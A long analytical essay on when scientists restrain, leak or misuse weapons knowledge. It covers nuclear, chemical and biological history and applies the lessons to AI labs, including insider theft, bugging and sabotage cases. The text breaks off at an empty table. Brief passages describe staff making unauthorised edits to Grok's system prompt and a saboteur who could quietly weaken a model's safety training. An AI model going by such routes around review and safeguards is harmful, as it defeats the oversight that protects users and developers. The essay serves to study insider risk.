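The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where Britain held ten German scientists from July 1945 to January 1946. British intelligence secretly recorded their conversations, and the government released the transcripts in 1992. When one scientist wondered whether the house had hidden microphones, Heisenberg laughed at the idea.

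On 6 August the scientists learned about Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first doubted the news. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said that German physicists had failed because, on principle, they had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission, replied that he did not believe this explanation but was thankful they had failed. Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would not have had the moral courage to ask the government for the huge workforce a bomb required.

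The journalist Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg had understood how to build a bomb and quietly steered the German government away from it. Critics of this view, including the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, point out that in the Farm Hall transcripts Heisenberg greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb would need on the evening he heard about Hiroshima, which suggests that he had never worked the problem out properly. About a week later he gave his colleagues a much better explanation. Powers's supporters can say that Heisenberg had known the answer all along, while critics can say that he was an excellent physicist who could work out how to build a bomb once he learned that it was possible.

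The transcripts fit technical mistakes and a lack of urgency better than organised resistance. The error over carbon had already pushed the German project towards scarce deuterium, and in 1942 its leaders expected a bomb to take too long to affect the war. Some scientists may also have been relieved not to face the choice. But Weizsäcker offered his moral explanation only after he knew that Germany had lost the war and the race.

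### The hydrogen bomb and the boycott of missile defence

Poor access and bad timing could explain the Franck group's failure, but opponents of the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had excellent access and spoke before the president decided. After the first Soviet atomic test that August, the US government considered a crash programme to build the weapon, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. It asked its official scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, for their opinion.

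On 30 October all eight members present advised against the programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, the committee's chairman, wrote that the United States should never build such a bomb because it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted Washington to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The advisers also had technical doubts, since nobody yet had a working design.

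On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Military leaders and some eminent physicists, including Teller and Lawrence, wanted the weapon. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would build one whatever the United States did. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and the first full test took place in November 1952.

Several physicists who had opposed the hydrogen bomb later helped develop it. Fermi worked on it at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe had refused to join the programme but changed his mind after the Korean War began. Oppenheimer's opposition later counted against him when he lost his security clearance.

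It is unclear whether the advice would have worked if Truman had followed it. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could have waited safely, because its atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack while it responded to any Soviet programme. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought Stalin would have read American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

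The largest organised refusal came in the mid-1980s, after President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences, some of them in space, against nuclear missiles. Physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois wrote a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. Several thousand professors and graduate students signed, including more than half of the faculty in the country's leading physics departments, by the organisers' count.

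The signatories argued that SDI would not work and would speed up the arms race. Supporters replied that protecting people from missiles was more moral than threatening revenge. The boycott did not stop the research. Companies and government laboratories did most of it, and SDI officials said they received more proposals from universities than they could fund. The pledge did make it harder for the government to claim that scientists supported the programme. Congress gave SDI less money than Reagan requested, but critics had also attacked its cost and feasibility, so nobody can isolate the pledge's effect.

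### What the cases share

Physicists tried to restrain weapons work in seven of these cases: the secrecy plan of 1939, the censorship of 1940, Rotblat's departure, the Franck Report, the petition, the 1949 advice and the SDI pledge. Only the censorship clearly achieved its immediate purpose. Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Khan each delivered secrets to the government he wanted to help.

Part of the explanation is that a spy needs only one willing recipient, while someone who wants restraint has to persuade colleagues or leaders. In 1945 the scientists' warnings also had to pass through officials who wanted the bomb. A direct route helps, but the advisers of 1949 had one and still failed to persuade a president who feared the Soviet Union more than the new weapon. Fear of a rival also explains why so many scientists joined the Manhattan Project. That fear supported restraint only in 1940, when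 keeping quiet helped their own side.

The seven cases are not a random sample, so one success among them does not give a success rate. People remember the Franck Report because the bombing went ahead, while a scientist who privately talked a superior out of a dangerous project would probably have left no record. The list of spies is incomplete too. American codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall from Soviet cables, but prosecutors never charged Hall, partly because a trial could have exposed the codebreaking. Other spies may have escaped notice.

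Quiet refusals are especially hard to count. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons, but his colleagues heard only that he was worried about his wife. If others left with a similar cover story and never wrote about it, their departures would look ordinary. Some physicists refused before they joined. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, and Franco Rasetti, one of Fermi's closest collaborators in Italy, both declined to work on the bomb, and the project found other people to do the work.

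## What chemists and biologists did

A generation before physicists, chemists had to choose whether to build new weapons, and biologists have faced that choice several times since. The record of the two fields includes the best-known pause that scientists have organised. It also includes attacks that trained scientists carried out, whereas the race for nuclear weapons included none.

### The chemists who joined Fritz Haber

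On 22 April 1915 the German army released chlorine gas against Allied troops near Ypres in Belgium. The initiative came largely from Fritz Haber, who directed a leading chemistry institute in Berlin. Friedrich and James describe him as one of four staff members under the colonel who commanded the gas units. Many senior officers had more scruples than Haber and at first openly detested chemical weapons, which went against at least the spirit of the Hague conventions of 1899 and 1907. In most of the nuclear cases, by contrast, scientists urged restraint on officials.

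Haber had no trouble finding help. His institute grew to ten departments and up to about 150 scientists and engineers, according to Ertl, a chemist who later worked there. The recruits included Otto Hahn, later a co-discoverer of fission, and James Franck, later the lead author of the Franck Report. Hahn recalled telling Haber that gas would violate the Hague conventions. Haber answered that the French had used it first and that it would save lives by ending the war sooner, and Hahn joined.

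Others compromised. The chemist Richard Willstätter fiercely opposed the war but agreed to work on protection against gas, according to Ouvry, a company that makes protective equipment. Protective work saves lives, but an army can use gas more freely when its own soldiers have good masks. A few scientists refused. The physicist Max Born later wrote that he had turned down an invitation to join. Hermann Staudinger, a German chemist working in neutral Switzerland, publicly criticised gas warfare, and Haber accused him of harming Germany.

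Haber's promise of a shorter war did not come true. Britain and France were using their own gas within months, and Kiewitz, a historian at the Max Planck Society, judges that gas had little strategic value overall. After the war Haber left Germany for a time because he expected the Allies to prosecute him as a war criminal. Instead he received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on making ammonia, so his part in gas warfare did little harm to his career.

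Haber was willing to give up a post on principle. In 1933 he resigned as director in protest at the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish staff, although his war service temporarily protected his own job. In 1915 he had followed his conscience by serving his country, so a lab that relies on conscience has to consider what its staff feel loyal to.

### Why thousands kept quiet about Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official guardians, but violated it for the rest of the country's existence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants in the Soviet programme. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical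 organisation. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later said that it employed more than 30,000 people.

Western governments learned the full scale of the programme from two senior scientists. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to France. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Alibek defected in 1992. Other defectors, whose names are still secret, also gave information.

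The federation estimates that between 1,000 and 2,000 Biopreparat scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. Suppose that 1,000 of them knew enough to expose the programme. One is publicly known to have done so between 1973, when the government founded Biopreparat, and 1989. That is 0.1% in 16 years, far below the 2% chance of reporting in the earlier examples. If each person has a 0.1% chance of reporting, a secret that 100 people share has a 9.5% chance of coming out. The estimate is rough because there may have been earlier informants who haven't been publicly named, and many of the experts probably knew only part of the programme.

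The others stayed silent partly because many were patriots who believed they were helping to defend their country, and many assumed that the United States was cheating too. Alibek wrote that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who blame the mistake on an American deception operation of the late 1960s that falsely suggested a secret biological programme.

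Biopreparat also offered better pay, housing and equipment than most Soviet scientific institutions. A scientist who spoke out would have lost all of this and risked prison. The security police had officers inside the institutes, and scientists had no independent court or newspaper to report to.

Compartmentalisation hid much of the programme from its own staff, though imperfectly. Biopreparat scientists learned about wider plans from military colleagues while working or relaxing together, according to a National Defense University paper on Soviet decision-making. The secret therefore spread among people who trusted each other but did not reach anyone who could stop the work. Pasechnik and Alibek held senior posts, knew far more than a junior researcher could, and were able to travel abroad.

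Some people outside the programme resisted quietly. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from the authorities at some risk to themselves. They published the evidence with American colleagues only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

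Pasechnik's report led Britain and the United States to press the Soviet leadership in private, and they obtained visits to some of the sites. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. A single well-placed specialist can therefore matter a great deal, but Pasechnik spoke about 16 years after the programme began and needed a foreign government to act on what he said.

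### Aum Shinrikyo's scientists

Haber and the Biopreparat staff worked for governments, but the scientists of Aum Shinrikyo made weapons for a Japanese religious cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten the end of the world. The cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

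The cult also tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but is not known to have harmed anyone with either. To find out why, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (*Aum Shinrikyo*, 2011) interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. Danzig's main explanation was that the cult lacked practical skill. He said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. The head of the biological programme, Seiichi Endo, had studied viruses and had little experience with bacteria.

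Not everyone accepts such a sharp contrast between the two sciences. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of policy on synthetic biology, cites scholars who think tacit knowledge matters in all scientific work, and even in using a bread machine. It also helped the cult's chemists that they could buy suitable equipment and materials on the open market.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes from the cult's failure that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many people claim. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, partly agrees, but blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task and warns that a later group might do better. The task also becomes easier if an AI model can guide a beginner through the practical problems.

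Secrecy made the cult's work worse. According to the study's summary in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), the cult's leaders did most of the sensitive work themselves, which limited the skills they could draw on. They also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. An AI lab's leaders would face the same difficulty if they wanted to misuse a model with only a few trusted people helping.

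A scientific education did not stop these men. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle personally took part in killings or attacks, while ordinary members often helped without knowing it. Bleek traces the violence back to 1988, when a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual and the leaders secretly disposed of the body. When the dead man's closest friend tried to leave, the cult killed him. Each crime made the next easier to contemplate and gave those involved another reason to stay, since they now feared prosecution if they left. Danzig and colleagues found that the leaders "persuaded, isolated or killed" anyone who objected, and found no sign of resistance when the group moved from ordinary weapons to chemicals and germs.

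People can become complicit step by step in ordinary organisations as well as in murderous cults. Someone who has signed a misleading safety report will find it harder to expose the next one. Objecting is therefore easiest at the beginning, when the specialist also has the least evidence.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American senators and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The government concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent more than 20 years working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

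The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the evidence against Ivins. Genetic tests linked the spores to a flask that he had created and looked after. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each set of letters was mailed, which was unusual for him, and he could not give a convincing reason. Investigators said they had ruled out everyone else who had access to the flask. They suggested that his motive was his failing vaccine programme, which revived after the attacks.

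In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found the scientific evidence in this case weaker than investigators had claimed. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the genetic similarities were consistent with the flask being the source, but that investigators had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising separately. The committee also disputed the claim that only Ivins had the specialised knowledge to prepare the spores, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted For Overstating Science In Anthrax Case* (2011).

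The committee took no position on whether Ivins was guilty, and it did not review the ordinary detective work. The FBI replied that its conclusion had always rested on the whole investigation. But much of the remaining evidence is circumstantial, and investigators had earlier focused on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same laboratory. He lived under public suspicion for years before they excluded him, and the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

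Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011) examined whether the Army should have noticed that Ivins was unwell. A federal judge had authorised the report, by a panel made up mostly of psychiatrists, to draw lessons from his mental health rather than decide his guilt. According to CBS News' *Panel*, the panel found that Ivins had a serious psychiatric history before the laboratory hired him in 1980, and said that this history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance. He left it off his annual medical forms, but he gave investigators the name of a psychiatrist and signed waivers that let them read his records. The investigators did not interview her or read the records.

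In his last months at work, many of his colleagues saw signs that his condition was getting worse, including a black eye from a drunken fall, but did not report them. The Army did not cut off his access to the strain used in the letters until November 2007, six years after the attacks.

The panel was judging in hindsight, and its chairman had advised the FBI on the case. Many people with psychiatric problems never hurt anyone. But it is hard to excuse failing to read records that Ivins had agreed to release, or letting someone work alone at night with such dangerous material. Under a nuclear reliability programme, his supervisor would have had to review him regularly, and a two-person rule would have required someone else to be present.

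If the government was right about Ivins, he had a motive that no nuclear spy had. A specialist who defends against a danger may gain money and status when the public fears it more. The investigators also relied on experts in his own field, including Ivins himself, who gave them samples from his flask that they later called questionable. An AI lab that suspected a member of its security team would have the same problem, because that person might understand the logs best.

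### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, met a small group of leading colleagues, including James Watson and David Baltimore. They published a letter that July asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks.

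The letter covered only the experiments the group considered most dangerous, which involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", in the words of the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

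The pause held for several reasons. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people asking for restraint were among those who could do them best. Most of the American laboratories relied on the same funder, which might refuse a grant to anyone who ignored the letter. The delay lasted only seven months, and biologists had plenty of other experiments to do. They also had reason to fear that, if they did nothing, politicians would impose stricter rules. No government was publicly demanding results, and nobody thought a rival was about to gain a decisive lead.

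It is less clear that the pause prevented any harm. Later experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than the scientists had feared, and NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. No one could have checked secret laboratories either. The Soviet government had just founded Biopreparat, partly to apply the new genetics to weapons, and it was not bound by a letter in a scientific journal.

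Some critics think the scientists were protecting themselves. One told Time that it was probably the first time "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". The researchers chose most of the participants and the questions to discuss, and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause. Berg was not one of the inventors, but he knew about the plan.

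The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns on the ethics of biotechnology, has republished an essay saying that the self-imposed pause worked and a later one arguing that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which may lead the public to accept a technology without having a say in it. Both can be right, and self-interest may even have helped the pause to last, since scientists who wanted to avoid outside regulation had a reason to keep their promise. But the pause is a poor guide to what specialists will do when restraint would mean losing their freedom to work or a great deal of money.

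### The scientists who knew about the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers of an international summit had declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to attempt such a birth before the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and found that he had forged ethical approval.

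Several American scientists had known of his plans. Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor at Rice University, said he had been in China when some of the parents gave consent. Deem's lawyers denied that he had done any research on human subjects in the project. Matthew Porteus of Stanford, who heard about the plan early in 2018, said he had spent at least half an hour telling He why it was wrong. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, learned of a pregnancy that April. According to emails obtained by the Associated Press, Mello objected to the project and asked not to be "kept in the loop", but remained an adviser.

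None of them alerted the public or, as far as anyone has shown, the Chinese authorities. Stanford investigated its own researchers and concluded that they had not taken part and had expressed serious concerns to He. Some of those who knew thought they had talked him out of it, or assumed that a hospital committee was supervising him. Others felt bound by confidentiality. It was also unclear who should receive a report about a scientist in another country.

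The scientists who objected privately faced nothing like the dangers in the Soviet Union, yet they still kept quiet in public. Objecting privately was easy and felt like doing something, but it left the decision with the person who wanted to go ahead. In 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended a confidential way to report unethical gene editing. Specialists who hear worrying news from a friend at another AI lab would need something similar, because their own employer's reporting channel has no authority over that lab.

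### When collective restraint holds

People who want AI developers to slow down often cite Asilomar. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) compares it with early work on AI safety, on points such as how new the concerns were. The 1974 pause was easier because the field was small, its researchers shared a funder and lost little by waiting, and nobody thought a rival was ahead. The two attempts to keep nuclear fission secret help show which of these conditions matter most.

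| Condition | Fission secrecy, 1939 | Fission censorship, 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people have to agree | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Shared funder | No | No | Largely | No |
| Low cost of waiting | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No rival thought to be ahead | No | No | Yes | No |
| Did restraint hold? | No | Yes | Yes | |

The censorship of 1940 held even though the scientists had no shared funder and feared Germany, because keeping results secret hindered Germany. Both successes needed agreement from only a few people, who gave up little. Three cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that a shared funder is helpful rather than essential, and that fear of a rival undermines restraint mainly when restraint means falling behind.

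AI comes closest to meeting the first condition, because the chief executives of a few labs could agree on a pause. But the agreement would have to include Chinese developers, and thousands of specialists could move to a company that stayed outside it.

No single funder has as much power over AI labs as NIH had over American biologists. The labs get their money from competing investors and from customers. But they depend on a few makers of advanced chips, and a government could use that dependence to enforce a pause. The chipmakers have little reason to enforce one unless the law requires it, because they profit from selling more chips.

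AI labs also have far more to lose by waiting than biologists did in 1974. A biologist who postponed an experiment lost a few months on one line of work, whereas a lab that stops training may lose customers and staff to a competitor, and its employees' shares may fall in value. Labs fear that their rivals will overtake them, and many American officials fear that China will overtake the United States. In March 2023 many AI researchers signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab agreed.

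The limits proposed in the 1974 letter were much narrower and left most of biology unrestricted. AI specialists may have a better chance of success with similarly narrow limits, such as removing instructions for biological weapons from a model's training data. A lab that does this loses few customers and makes its own models less dangerous, even if a rival refuses to do the same.

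## Theft, spying and sabotage by insiders at AI labs

Most of the nuclear spies acted out of political conviction or national loyalty, whereas the AI company insiders accused by prosecutors and employers seem mostly to have wanted a better job or a business of their own. Only a few of these AI cases are public, and some are still before the courts.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019. He worked on the software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models, so he had authorised access to confidential documents about their hardware and software. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied these documents to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

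The documents described Google's custom AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026) puts the total he copied at about 14,000 pages. The indictment listed seven categories of trade secrets, none of which consisted of model weights.

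Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. The offer was worth about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to build software for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about either company. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned the company's experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

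Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but did not notice Ding's uploads for a year and a half. On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected it. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the first account. Over the next few weeks he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

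Google found the earlier uploads around 29 December, after learning that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It searched his network activity records and found that he had uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files. By then, about 19 months had passed since the first upload and nearly eight since the last one to that account. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

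Investigators also found that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance on three days when Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at the office. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes the employee as an intern. The weakness of the two-person rule is that a junior colleague who will do such a favour might also approve a file transfer without asking why.

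A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, but he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads he was charged over.

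On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, while the defence wanted three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint puts the fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500.

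In an August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the later sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Even a disorganised thief can be persistent, and Google took 19 months to catch this one.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). One of them, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, denies investing in Zhisuan, The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture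 firm in Google AI secrets case* reports. The indictment describes an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital.

Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents, and that nobody had shown he sold them. The jury rejected this defence. But if the lawyers were right about the access, Google had exposed its secrets to many other people who might have copied them. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), based on a reporter's visits to the trial, presents Ding as a man who dreamed of becoming a successful entrepreneur. That motive fits the evidence better than service to a foreign government, though if Zhisuan had succeeded, it could have helped China's AI industry whatever he intended.

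### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recordings at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer from Saudi Arabia, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 the company's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and government briefings. Prosecutors say Alfozan put it there about two days earlier. OpenAI fired him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. He faces one charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

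The room had no security camera when someone installed the recorder. Cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). An unattended bag in another room held his wallet, identification and a similar recorder. OpenAI says it used its own models to trace the device to him. Prosecutors also say he asked an AI chatbot for help building it, including how to make it start recording when someone spoke, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

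Later filings suggest the recording may have lasted much longer than two days. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, prosecutors found on his laptop more than 160 hours of recordings made over three weeks in September. At least one captured a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. If those dates are right, somebody must have placed a recorder in the building well before 28 September. Prosecutors also accuse him of photographing a confidential document with the terms of a deal between OpenAI and another company.

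Much of the argument in court has been about his connections in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said that he was often in touch with a member of the royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for a Saudi AI project. They said he was also in contact with the communications minister and his ministry, and that he repeatedly asked OpenAI's coding tool for details of the company's meetings with the ministry and with a Saudi state-backed AI company. In a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both.

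Alfozan's Saudi contacts and his interest in Saudi deals have an innocent explanation. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, was well known among people with ties to both Silicon Valley and the kingdom, and hosted a discussion that the minister attended. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. That could explain why he built a gadget, but if the prosecutors' account is true, it hardly explains the recordings of dozens of meetings that he had no right to attend.

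Prosecutors also said that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the defendant's wife and baby son, who flew home from the United States after his arrest. The defence replied that the official is the wife's brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and plans to return, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*.

A judge had refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee. In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said Alfozan's computer contained trade-secret material. This does not prove theft,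 because an engineer may have such material for legitimate reasons. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. It said this early in the investigation and had an interest in reassuring customers, but prosecutors have since made nothing public that contradicts its claim about the weights. The recordings could still have exposed discussions of research, product plans and partnerships.

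In both cases American officials pointed to a foreign government before they could prove its involvement. After Ding's conviction a senior FBI official said that he had stolen secrets "on behalf of China's government", but the judge later found too little evidence for that. After Alfozan's arrest Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting American technology from foreign threats. That investigation continues, and prosecutors have said it may lead to more serious charges. But a count of foreign spies at AI companies based on official announcements would probably be too high.

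### Engineers who left for a competitor

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its model Grok. According to xAI's complaint, Li sold about $7 million of company shares, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files to his own storage on 25 July, three days before resigning. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August in a review of its security logs, and that Li admitted taking files when it confronted him. In September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

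xAI then sued OpenAI too, and accused it of recruiting staff to obtain secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint because xAI had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it. The two companies are not only competitors. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, co-founded OpenAI and has been fighting it in court for years, so xAI had reasons to sue beyond the value of the files.

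OpenAI has also accused a former employee of taking files to Apple, but as with Li, the employer's account is not proof.

Such disputes were common in the technology industry long before the AI boom. An engineer who changes jobs may use general skills but not the old employer's files, and people disagree about the boundary between the two. If the files go to another American lab with safeguards, the harm is mainly commercial. The copying would be much more serious if the files explained how to get around a model's safeguards, or if the new employer had no safeguards. Li's alleged copying was discovered after 17 days, much sooner than Ding's, but the files had left the company by then.

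### Sabotage and unauthorised changes

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with the training of a model in a research project. It had dismissed him that August. According to rumours on social media, the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said that these figures were seriously exaggerated and that its commercial products were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Chinese media reported that he was unhappy with how his team shared out computing resources, and that he denied responsibility.

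An intern has little authority and usually a short record with the employer, but this one apparently had enough access to disrupt other people's experiments. The sabotage seems to have made training runs fail and wasted computer time. Colleagues will eventually investigate a run that keeps failing, but a saboteur who weakened a model's safety training and left the model otherwise working normally would be much harder to find.

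xAI has had two incidents with the instructions that its chatbot Grok receives before each conversation. In February 2025 users found that Grok had orders to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to its instructions and had got around the normal review of such changes.

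Users noticed the May change within hours because it made Grok behave strangely. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten the review and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible, so outsiders cannot tell whether that person defied the company's leaders or thought they would approve. Musk himself had often made similar claims about South Africa. The episode is evidence that somebody could change a product used by millions of people without the required approval, but weak evidence about that person's motive.

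### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

No public case shows an employee of a leading lab stealing the weights of one of its most capable models. Ding took documents about chips and data centres, and the allegations against Alfozan concern conversations and documents. xAI accused Li of taking confidential files, but its public allegations do not establish that he took a complete model.

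The weights of less closely guarded models have leaked through people outside the developer. In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. These leaks show that every partner with a copy adds people who might leak it. They reveal little about the loyalty of the developers' own staff, because both companies had chosen to give copies to outsiders.

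A partner can also expose a model without having the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic faced a report that unauthorised people had used the restricted Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Such access gives an intruder much less than the weights would, because the developer can cut it off and may have records of the requests. But an intruder who needs only one answer, such as a way into a computer system, may get it before anyone notices.

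### What the insiders wanted

| Case | Target | Known or alleged motive | Time before discovery | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
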